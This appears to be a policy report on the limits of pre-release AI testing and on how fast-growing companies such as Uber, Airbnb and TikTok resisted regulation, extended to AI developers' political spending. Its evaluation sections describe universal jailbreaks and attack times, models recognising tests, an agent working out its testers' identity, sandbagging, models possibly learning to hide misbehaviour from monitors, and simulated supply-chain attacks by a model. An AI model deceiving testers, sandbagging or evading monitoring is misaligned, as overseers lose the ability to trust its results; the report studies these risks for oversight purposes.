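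In a more recent case, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity risk, a first for one of the company's models. On 28 September, 25 days after release, AISI published a new evaluation that tested for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. In simulations, Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI may have known this and told OpenAI well before publishing, but the public learned the full result only after customers had the model. The same was true of the flaw reported after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

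### Safeguards fall quickly, but fixes need checking

AISI's tests of safeguards, by contrast, turn up flaws quickly. AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work across a range of harmful requests, and by December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse. The same kind of test took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on a model released six months later.

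Attack time, meaning how long specialists take to jailbreak a model, varies widely. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric", and a novice would probably need far longer than a specialist.

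All of these attacks fit inside a three-day window, so a short evaluation can show that someone can defeat a model's safeguards. It is more likely to miss whether the fix works. According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

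Stronger safeguards could make the first search slow as well. Another 40-fold increase from seven hours would mean 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work for one expert. That is an extrapolation, though. The six hours for GPT-5.5 in 2026 are not evidence that such an increase is under way, and attack methods are improving too.

### Is time the main limit?

Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which makes it hard to separate the effect of limited time from that of the other limits. *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (gentic.news, 2026) reports that Apollo's preliminary testing found no "egregious misalignment", meaning no blatant pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. But the model showed signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it was being tested), so its good behaviour in the tests was weak evidence, as was later the case for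 GPT-6 Astra.

Apollo would have learned little from repeating the original tests for another month, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may do so every time. The extra month could have been valuable only for developing new methods, such as tests that were harder to recognise.

Convincing test environments are hard to build. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent inside one of its closed test environments worked out the institute's name, identified a human operator, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken initial countermeasures. A model that knows it is being tested can also sandbag, or deliberately score below its ability. By December 2025 AISI had shown that models can sandbag when told to, but had not yet caught one doing so unprompted.

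Deeper access can help more than extra days with these problems. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI tools to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had built and tested the model, and METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that those answers made it more confident that the results were not misleading. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, METR worried that further training might teach later models to hide misbehaviour from monitoring rather than to stop misbehaving. It wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

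METR got more of that access in a project in early 2026 that assessed risk across whole companies. METR (2026) said in its June progress report that the breadth and depth of this work let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. It considered periodic assessments of this kind "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing one model at its public release.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that models score too high for the results to be used to distinguish between them or measure the best ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure of 270 hours was far beyond the range in which METR trusted its tasks, and more runs on the same tasks would not have extended that range. Harder tasks would, but an evaluator can build those between releases, without access to the new model. AISI found that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing power changed its measured ability,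 so a team on a tight budget could run low-cap tests for weeks and still underestimate the model.

### When more days would help

Time is therefore a limit, though often not the only one. Extra days help most when evaluators know what they would do next and have the access to do it. With more time, METR could have built better scaffolds for o3, and AISI could have checked the repairs to GPT-5.5. Human studies also take longer than a short evaluation allows.

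A modest update needs less evaluation time. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement on the threats it examined, partly because nothing critical to those risks had changed in the model's design or training. Another month of testing would probably have changed that judgement less than it would have changed METR's view of o1-preview. A longer evaluation can also create a problem, because the developer may keep changing the model during testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could end up with detailed results for a version too different from the one customers receive.

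## How have companies used fast growth to limit regulation, and how often has it worked?

When testers miss a danger and someone finds it after release, officials have to act against a product that people already use. Companies in other industries have put officials in that position many times since about 2010, sometimes on purpose. Most of the evidence comes from ride-hailing, because Uber and its rivals fought over the same few questions in dozens of cities and states and did not always win.

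### Changing the law as part of the business plan

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) gave the strategy its name. The term means going into a business with a plan that relies to a significant degree on getting the law changed. Ordinary lobbying is different. In the working-paper version, Barry and Pollman (2016) point out that American carmakers have long lobbied against fuel-economy rules, but nobody founded those companies on a plan to repeal laws that made car production illegal. Uber, by contrast, needed the law to change because many cities limited the number of taxis and fixed their fares.

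The company begins in a legal grey area and starts selling without asking permission. New technology makes this easier because its lawyers can argue, for example, that lawmakers didn't have smartphone apps in mind when they wrote the taxi code. Uber reportedly ignored an order from transit regulators to stop in San Francisco, its first city. It paid its drivers' fines in Paris. Barry and Pollman judge that whether such a company is obeying the law is "not a first-order concern" for it at this stage.

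The company then tries to grow "too big to ban" before officials can respond. Legislators may need years to notice a business, debate it, pass a rule and enforce it, and a company with enough investment can win a large following in that time. Uber once cut its prices by a quarter in two Californian cities but compensated its drivers for the loss, so it was paying part of the cost of each ride. The low prices brought in riders who would complain if a politician took the service away.

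When officials do act, the company gets its users to put pressure on them. After Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating in 2014, Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him within days. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and some weeks later the company had a temporary permit. Uber used the emails and the lobbyists at the same time, so it is hard to say which worked.

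Barry and Pollman note that a company can succeed without a new statute, because it gains just as much if a regulator credibly promises not to enforce the old one.

### Which companies can do it

The strategy suits some businesses much better than others because the company has to add users quickly and cheaply. Software firms can do this, but an advertising agency can't because it does custom work for each client. The company also has to reach its users directly, and knowing where they live helps it direct each of them to the right legislator.

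The mix of users also affects a company's chances of changing the law. Barry and Pollman cite research showing that American laws change more readily when high earners want the change, but add that stories about people of modest means win more sympathy. Uber's users in New York included both well-paid people who wanted a car on a rainy night and residents of outer boroughs where cabs were scarce, and its drivers could say that they needed the income. Tesla, which wanted to sell cars directly to customers in states that required independent dealers, had a harder time finding sympathetic customers when its cheapest car cost $70,000.

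The odds also depend on which law a company is up against. A company may treat a fine as a business expense, but executives are more careful when they could go to prison. In some American states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and payment start-ups have been more cautious there. City and state politics are also cheaper to influence than national politics, and a company that loses in one city can try the next. When Portland, Oregon, kept Uber out, the company opened in the suburbs and across the river in Vancouver, Washington, then used its presence there to pressure the city.

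Fast growth helps companies least in court, because a judge with life tenure has little reason to care how many people like a product. The file-sharing service Napster and the television-streaming company Aereo had eager users, but both went bankrupt after losing copyright cases in federal court. Makers of video recorders, however, won their copyright case in the US Supreme Court. In Congress, Federal Express helped to get air cargo deregulated in 1977, within two years of starting to lobby hard for it.

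Barry and Pollman drew these conditions from well-known cases, so the conditions naturally fit those cases. They are more useful as a guide to later disputes, including any over AI models, which have many users but much of whose regulation is national.

### Why politicians may back down before a fight

A popular company may not have to mobilise anyone if politicians already fear angering consumers who have built its service into their daily lives. Culpepper and Thelen (2020) call this advantage "platform power" in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*. They contrast it with older explanations of business influence, in which companies win politicians over through lobbying and donations, or politicians hold back because they fear that a company will stop investing.

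Consumers side with a company against regulation only if they both depend on it and love it. Americans once depended on U.S. Steel but did not love it, while Lego's customers love Lego but can manage without it. Culpepper and Thelen argue that consumers both depend on and love companies such as Amazon and Google, so people who might otherwise want the government to restrain a dominant company take its side.

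If Culpepper and Thelen are right, a count of public fights understates the effect, because politicians drop some proposals without ever voicing them. The lack of a record also makes the theory hard to test. Culpepper and Thelen call their work primarily conceptual, and much of their evidence concerns trust in companies. For example, they cite a 2018 survey of 4,734 American adults in which 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even at some cost to freedom of information, but only 39% wanted the government to do it. Such figures make it plausible that politicians deferred to companies, but don't show that they did.

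The alliance between a company and its users can also break if users discover that the company's interests conflict with their own, or if an event leads them to think as citizens instead of consumers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through the big internet companies. Culpepper and Thelen credit the outcry with helping strengthen the European privacy law then under discussion. After a scandal over Facebook users' data in 2018, California's legislature took a privacy bill from draft to law in a week. Facebook still had an enormous number of users, but they had reason to side with the legislators on this issue.

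### New York in 2015 and 2018

In the summer of 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the growth of Uber and similar services while the city studied their effect on traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed riders a 25-minute wait and then led them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also offered free rides to a protest and ran television advertisements in which drivers said the work had helped their families. The city dropped the plan in July.

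Three years later, on 8 August 2018, New York's city council voted 39–6 to freeze new licences for a year, and separately to set a minimum wage for drivers, as Fleishman (2018) reported in *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*. Taxi drivers were losing income, and six had killed themselves in the preceding months. A report to the city's taxi commission had suggested a minimum of $17.22 an hour for app drivers, to cover a $15 wage and the cost of the car. Only 15% of app drivers earned that much. Uber's 2015 advertisements had focused on its drivers, but by 2018 their low pay had become an argument for regulating the company.

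New York City froze new for-hire vehicle licences for a year only after the fleet had already grown large. Uber had added almost 12,000 cars in its first four years in the city, according to figures that Barry and Pollman cite, and by August 2018 about 80,000 vehicles were working for all the app services. The two counts don't cover the same companies, but the fleet had clearly grown several times over. The council left those vehicles on the road. In *No new FHV vehicle licenses for one year*, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2018) told existing licence holders that the change would not affect them, and it continued to license wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Fleishman also quotes Uber's observation that 35,000 licensed for-hire vehicles were not in use, so companies could expand by persuading their owners to drive.

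Uber's victory in 2015 therefore delayed a cap by three years, and the growth in those years became the starting point for the next rule. Bloomberg's *New York approves first U.S. cap on Uber, app-based cab drivers* (2018) described the vote as a sign that politicians had changed their attitude to such companies. The politicians were willing to stop further growth, which is easier than taking work away from tens of thousands of drivers.

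### London, Austin and California

London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence on 22 September 2017, citing how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. More than 500,000 people signed Uber's petition within about a day, and more than 800,000 eventually did. Uber could legally keep operating while it appealed. In June 2018 a magistrate granted it a 15-month licence with conditions, but by then the company had accepted that the original refusal was right and had changed how it was run. The authority refused a longer licence in 2019, and Uber won in court again in 2020.

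The petition may have made the regulator more cautious, but the court based its decision on whether Uber was now fit to hold a licence. Londoners kept the service, with the reforms the regulator wanted. The right to operate during an appeal probably helped Uber more than the petition did, because riders and drivers never had to find an alternative.

Uber and Lyft asked voters in Austin, Texas, to replace a city regulation and lost. In December 2015, the city council had passed an ordinance that required drivers to undergo fingerprint checks. The companies backed a petition for a replacement ordinance, Proposition 1, and paid for mailers, television advertisements and free rides to the polls. *Uber, Lyft set to leave Texas city over fingerprinting rule* (2016) put the cost at $8.6 million, making it the most expensive campaign in the city's history. On 7 May 2016, voters rejected the proposition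 by 48,673 to 38,539, according to The Texas Tribune (2016), which means the companies spent about $223 for each vote they won.

After losing a vote in Austin, Uber and Lyft announced that they would stop operating there two days later. About a year after the vote, in May 2017, Texas replaced cities' ride-hailing rules with statewide ones that did not require fingerprints, and both companies returned.

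Large companies can use a ballot measure to exempt themselves from a law, as Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies did in California. A state law passed in 2019 would have made many app drivers employees, with the right to benefits such as overtime pay. The companies responded with Proposition 22, which kept drivers as independent contractors and gave them more limited benefits. They spent more than $200 million and put campaign messages in their apps. About 59% of voters approved the measure in November 2020, and California's supreme court upheld it in 2024. Legislators need a seven-eighths majority to amend it, which makes it very hard to change.

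Money alone doesn't explain these results, since the companies outspent their opponents in Austin and still lost. Kathleen Thelen told Good Authority, a political science website, that platform power goes well beyond the influence companies gain through lobbying and campaign contributions. But the California campaign was so well funded that we can't tell from the vote how much riders' loyalty contributed.

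### Airbnb in San Francisco

About six months before the Austin campaign, Airbnb ran one of similar size in San Francisco and won. It spent $8.4 million against Proposition F, which would have tightened the city's limits on short-term rentals. More than 2,000 volunteers, many of them hosts and guests, knocked on 285,000 doors. Opponents of the measure ran over 120 minutes of television advertising for every minute run by supporters. Voters rejected it in November 2015 by ten percentage points.

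Airbnb's hosts in San Francisco had a stronger reason to campaign than Uber and Lyft's riders in Austin, because many hosts relied on the rent. Airbnb was also defending the existing law, which it had already helped to change in its favour, whereas Uber and Lyft were asking voters to overturn one. Barry and Pollman describe a general bias towards the status quo in American policy, which helped Airbnb in San Francisco.

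But the city later made Airbnb responsible for listings whose hosts had not registered, and Airbnb settled a lawsuit over the rule in 2017. When the company removed unregistered hosts in January 2018, its listings in the city fell by about half. Officials had been unable to tighten the limits at the ballot box, but enforcing registration had much of the same effect.

### Where popularity did not prevent a ban

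Uber launched UberPop in Amsterdam in 2014. The service let people without taxi licences carry passengers in their own cars, which Dutch law did not allow. A tribunal ruled against Uber that December. Uber kept running the service and campaigned for a new taxi law, while inspectors fined drivers and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation. Uber ended the service in November 2015, and in 2019 it paid about €2.3 million to settle the case.

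The Dutch authorities had several of the advantages that Barry and Pollman list. They were enforcing a national law, the dispute went to a tribunal, and both Uber and its drivers faced penalties. Users also lost little, because they could still book licensed drivers in the same app. This resembles a government making an AI developer replace one model while people keep using the assistant.

TikTok had far more users and did worse in Congress. In March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee was about to vote on a bill to ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok urged its users to call their representatives, and the calls overwhelmed some offices. The campaign did not reassure legislators who worried that China could use the app to influence Americans. The committee approved the bill 50–0 on 7 March, Congress passed the law in April, and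 the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

The government then didn't enforce the law for a year. TikTok shut down for less than a day. President Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, told the Justice Department not to act and repeatedly extended the deadline. He had said he had a soft spot for TikTok because he thought it had helped him with young voters. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that gave other investors a majority of a new US joint venture, and it kept just under 20%. Congress got a change of ownership, but the president negotiated the terms after the law's deadline had passed.

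The e-cigarette company Juul began selling its product in 2015, before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained authority over e-cigarettes in August 2016. The agency let products already on the market stay on sale while their makers prepared applications, and in 2017 it postponed the deadline for most of these applications to 2022. A court later moved the deadline up to 2020. By late 2018, Juul had about three-quarters of the US retail market. The share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018.

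The FDA refused Juul's application in June 2022, saying the company's safety data were insufficient and conflicting. A court suspended the refusal the next day, and the agency soon put it on hold to review the application further. In July 2025 the agency authorised Juul's device and its tobacco and menthol refills. By then the company had dropped its fruit flavours and lost its market lead.

The FDA may have authorised Juul because the product had become too established to remove, or because the fuller review changed the agency's mind about the evidence. The first explanation is less convincing because Juul was much weaker commercially by 2025 than in 2018. The clearer consequence of deferring the review is that millions of people, many of them teenagers, used the product before the FDA had decided whether it should be on sale.

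### How often does it work?

Among these eight fights, only UberPop ended with a product leaving its market for good. In Austin and California, the companies got rules close to the ones they wanted. In the other cases, officials eventually got something, whether a cap on growth, better safety practices, registration, new owners or fewer flavours. But famous cases are a poor sample because journalists and scholars write about companies that became large enough to fight, and a start-up that regulators stopped in its first month may leave no trace.

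*By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) provides the best systematic evidence. It tracks ride-hailing laws in all 50 American states from 2012 to 2019, a total of 400 state-years. For each state-year, it records whether a company asked users to sign an online petition to the state government, which happened in about 10% of them, and what share of the state's registered lobbyists worked for ride-hailing companies.

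They measured when each state first passed a law legalising ride-hailing and how many of four strict rules it then imposed: insurance above the level the companies had accepted, fingerprint checks, an extra commercial licence for drivers and annual vehicle inspections by a third party. The taxi industry wanted all four rules, and the ride-hailing companies opposed them.

| | Legalisation | Strict user-protection rules |
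|---|---|---|
| Companies mobilised users | Rate about 4.7 times as high | More than 75% higher |
| One standard deviation more lobbying | Rate almost 50% higher | 20% lower |

The first figure comes from a survival model, which estimates how likely a state is to legalise ride-hailing at a given time if it has not already done so. The coefficient for mobilising users was 1.555, and e^1.555 is about 4.7. Mobilising users and lobbying were both associated with faster legalisation, but mobilisation was associated with stricter rules and lobbying with looser ones.

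The 75% increase in strict rules amounts to roughly half a rule, because states with legal ride-hailing had on average 0.83 of the four. By 2019, ride-hailing was legal in 49 states, but only five required fingerprints and 14 required third-party inspections. Companies that mobilised their users still did well compared with the taxi industry they were displacing.

### Why mobilised users might bring stricter rules

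Wen and colleagues attribute the pattern to interests that companies and users share. Riders and Uber both wanted ride-hailing to be legal. But riders also wanted to get home safely, and the companies resisted safety rules that raised costs or slowed driver recruitment. In a 2016 survey that the researchers cite, 76% of ride-hailing users considered insurance, driver registration and identification plates essential. Users who signed a petition reminded legislators that they were watching, and legislators could please them by both allowing the service and regulating it.

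The researchers tested four ways in which this might happen:

- **Attention.** Legislators might try harder to please the public when their seats are at risk. Mobilisation had stronger links with both legalisation and strict rules in states where the parties were more evenly matched.
- **Publicity.** A petition might draw press coverage, including coverage of assaults and crashes. Where the press had reported more on such incidents, mobilisation did less for legalisation and more for strict rules.
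- **Compromise.** Companies might accept strict rules as the price of becoming legal. But the link remained when the researchers counted only rules passed after legalisation, which counts against this explanation.
- **Users with their own views.** Some petitions let people edit the message to legislators. Mobilisation went with stricter rules when they could do so, and had no statistically significant link with strictness when they could not.

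The last result is the most intriguing but probably the weakest. Wen and colleagues could not read the messages, so they do not know whether users asked for stricter rules. The estimates for petitions with and without editable messages also differ by only about 1.6 standard errors if treated as independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

A more general problem with the study is that companies chose where to mobilise their users. They may have done so mainly in states where they faced strong opposition, which might have passed strict rules anyway. The researchers controlled for taxi protests, taxi lobbying, local bans and several features of each state. They also used protests by Airbnb hosts to predict where ride-hailing companies would mobilise, assuming those protests would not directly affect ride-hailing laws. But they acknowledge that political fights over the two industries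 may be connected, and they make no causal claims.

The number of signatures did not predict either result. Whether a company mobilised its users at all mattered more, though the signature counts came from incomplete archives and press reports. Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, but its lobbying continued to grow, and by 2016 it had 370 lobbyists in 44 states. The researchers suggest that Uber may have learned about the drawbacks of asking its users for help.

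### Was it a strategy, or were the products just popular?

A company can become hard to restrict without planning to. Investors encourage fast growth for ordinary commercial reasons, especially in ride-hailing, where more drivers mean shorter waits and more riders mean more work for drivers. Uber's cheap fares would have made business sense even in a city with no taxi laws, so they are weak evidence that it planned to make itself hard to restrict.

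Better evidence comes from what a company did before officials acted. Uber knew when it entered many cities that its service might be illegal there, and it prepared for a political fight. While Portland's rules still blocked its service, the company ran a one-day promotion delivering free ice cream there and built a database of potential supporters. Almost 1,700 people signed its petition. Uber also hired David Plouffe, who had managed Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign, and he compared its customers to campaign volunteers.

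TikTok and Juul are weaker examples of companies using fast growth to limit regulation. TikTok grew because people liked the videos, and it turned to its users when Congress threatened it. Juul was still a fairly small company when the FDA postponed its deadlines, and the postponement applied to the whole industry, so Juul's size is very unlikely to have caused it. Both companies still benefited from having many customers by the time officials tried to remove their products.

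Officials can deter companies from deliberately using fast growth to limit regulation by punishing illegal launches or requiring companies to disclose political campaigns aimed at their users. Neither measure helps with a legal product that becomes popular on its merits. For those products, officials have to either decide on restrictions early or accept that later ones will be more disruptive. Facebook made an early decision easier by announcing its Libra currency in 2019, before anyone used it.

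### The case for launching first

Defenders of companies like Uber argue, with good reason, that the old rules needed challenging. Limits on taxi numbers greatly benefited the owners of scarce licences and slightly harmed each of millions of passengers, so the owners had far more reason to organise than passengers did. New York's fleet of licensed yellow cabs grew only from about 12,000 to 13,000 over 75 years. Barry and Pollman argue that companies can correct such failures by making it easy for the public to take part in politics.

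People can also judge a product better once they can use it. Before Uber, a New Yorker in an outer borough might not have known how much better the service could be, and no forecast would have persuaded them as well as using it. If regulators had required approval first, the taxi industry could have used the process to keep its rivals out. The users who emailed City Hall in 2015 had a real interest in the outcome, even though Uber had prompted them to write.

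But Barry and Pollman think a popular change in the law can still be a bad one. They imagine a town that relaxes its pollution rules to please a local company. Voters in the town may support the change because the dirty water flows downstream and mostly harms other towns. Users may also misjudge a product when they lack information about its risks, as Juul's teenage customers probably did.

Companies also ask for reforms that suit them, which may be narrower than those the public needs. Tesla won the right to sell directly to customers in New Jersey, but the law allowed it only four dealerships and covered only zero-emission carmakers that had a licence before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. Uber fought limits on competition that many economists disliked, but also pressed for less insurance and weaker background checks than regulators wanted.

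The defence is therefore strongest when users can see a product's faults and suffer most of the harm themselves. A rider can tell whether a car arrives on time and how much it costs, but not whether the company has checked the driver's record. The problem is worse for an AI model that could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Satisfied users would have no way of noticing that ability, and most victims might never have used the model.

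## Who now has a stake in keeping AI models available?

Uber could call on its riders and drivers when officials tried to restrict it. AI developers have more kinds of potential defenders: ordinary users, businesses that build on a model, government agencies that use one, investors and infrastructure partners who pay for the computing, and political groups funded by the industry. A group with something to lose may not act to protect it, and these five differ greatly in how much they have done so.

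### Users and the return of GPT-4o

The best-known user revolt over an AI model was against the model's developer, OpenAI. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed several older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many people liked GPT-4o's warm, chatty manner, and some treated it as a companion. They complained on Reddit and X, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within a day OpenAI's Sam Altman said paying users would get the model back. By 12 August it was back in their menus, and he promised plenty of notice before any later removal.

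OpenAI gave that notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. Altman had said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could have been as many as 800,000 people, about the number who signed Uber's London petition. By then OpenAI also faced lawsuits from families who blamed GPT-4o for relatives' suicides.

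Users' attachment to a model would probably protect it less well against a regulator than against its developer. In August 2025 users could threaten OpenAI's income, and the company could easily satisfy them because it still had the model. A regulator doesn't depend on subscriptions, so users would have to put pressure on it through politicians. GPT-4o's admirers also had no professional help in organising, because OpenAI wanted to stop running the model. A developer fighting a government order would have a reason to organise its users, as Uber did, but there is no well-documented case of one using its assistant to urge users to contact their legislators. The protests over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 are a closer test of whether users can sway a government, since the US government had forced that withdrawal.

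A new product can gain millions of users before evaluators finish a full set of tests. ChatGPT had a million users five days after its launch in 2022. Meta's personal agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada after about a month and a half, according to the CNA report *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). At that average rate, Muse would have added about 6 million accounts during a test of 20 business days. But those people signed up for Muse, and Meta can replace the model it runs on without asking them to sign up again.

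### Businesses and government agencies

Businesses have more practical reasons than most users to care about a particular model. A software company that has written its prompts around one model and checked hundreds of outputs has to repeat some of that work when the model changes. Still, many businesses can switch quickly if they must. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding start-up Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude models. Windsurf complained, looked for capacity elsewhere and offered its customers a discount on Google's Gemini.

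Business customers have lobbied mostly against general rules, not in defence of a particular model. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. One signatory, Mistral, develops models itself, so the letter was not purely a customers' campaign. The Commission went ahead with the Act's obligations for general-purpose models that August, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months.

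Government agencies became customers at very low prices. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for $1 for a year, and Google followed with an offer of less than 50 cents. The offers resemble Uber's subsidised fares, but a company that only wanted to win later contracts would make them too.

The clearest sign of dependence came in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Despite his anger at the company, he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to comply, accepting that they could not stop at once. But the dispute shows that a government customer can turn against its supplier, and no agency is known to have campaigned publicly to keep a model. Any internal resistance would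 be hard for outsiders to see.

### Investors and infrastructure partners

Much larger sums depend on the industry's continued growth. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. The paper argues that this capital is a bet on speed and will prevent the companies from slowing down.

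That argument applies more to the industry than to any one model. A data centre that runs a flawed model can run its replacement the next day, so a supplier of computing power loses little if a government withdraws one version. It loses much more if a new rule delays every release by months, because the developer still owes money for computing capacity while it waits for income. The $517 billion is also an upper estimate of agreements, not money already spent, and some agreements may allow cutbacks.

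Investors and suppliers have defended these interests openly. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the US Capitol in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have become two of the largest donors in AI politics. Shareholders can also react by selling. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) connects a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares to the Democrats' victory in the November elections, though markets fall for many reasons. A fall of that size would give politicians a reason to hesitate even without lobbying from investors.

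### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, did most of the AI industry's election spending. One of them, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

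The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. The radio station WYSU (2026) reported that in February Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network, as Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

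AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million benefiting Democrats and $28.8 million benefiting Republicans. The researcher Molly White compiled these figures from election filings for *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). They combine spending by supporters and opponents of AI regulation, so they overstate what the opponents spent.

More than a quarter of the money went into one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for Bores at about $15 million, while Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

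The networks then mostly avoided close races. According to Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Their largest spending on such a race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

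*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This is weak evidence about AI, because crypto groups accounted for more than two-thirds of the combined spending. The defeats also don't prove that the money had no effect. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that crypto groups also give to candidates who are bound to win, as a reward for loyalty. They gain influence when lawmakers fear becoming the next target, and election results don't show when a lawmaker quietly drops a bill.

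The industry could have spent much more. Tech Oversight's *Election 2026* (2026), a tracker by a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, counted $237 million raised by 17 AI-related committees by 12 June. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists two more committees, which it describes as dormant, with $65 million from Meta. If those figures are about right, the committees can pay for another round of election spending.

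### The campaign to override state AI laws

Leading the Future's main aim is federal preemption, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress rejected limits on state AI laws twice in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them, according to NOTUS. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the first attempt from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the second attempt that November.

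President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI rules. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these steps and reports the objection by EPIC, a privacy group, that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

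By June, state legislatures were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The main exception was Colorado, which replaced its broad AI act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried the change, but legislators had already postponed the act in 2025, before either suit was filed.

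In Congress, the proposals have become narrower. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group objected (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, with transparency reports and audits for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still make rules for the people and businesses that use AI. By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

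The direction changed after the election. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protected people more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading bill is being revised along those lines. A state could then keep a stricter audit rule for developers, though someone would have to decide what counts as stricter. In more than a year, the campaign has weakened at most one important state law, and the federal law it wanted may end up protecting the others.

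### Polls, data centres and developers who want rules

Opinion polls give politicians little reason to expect a revolt against AI regulation. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In April 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 58% worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far. These surveys are more than a year old, and their questions did not involve giving up a tool people used, so someone who wanted strict rules might still be furious if an assistant disappeared.

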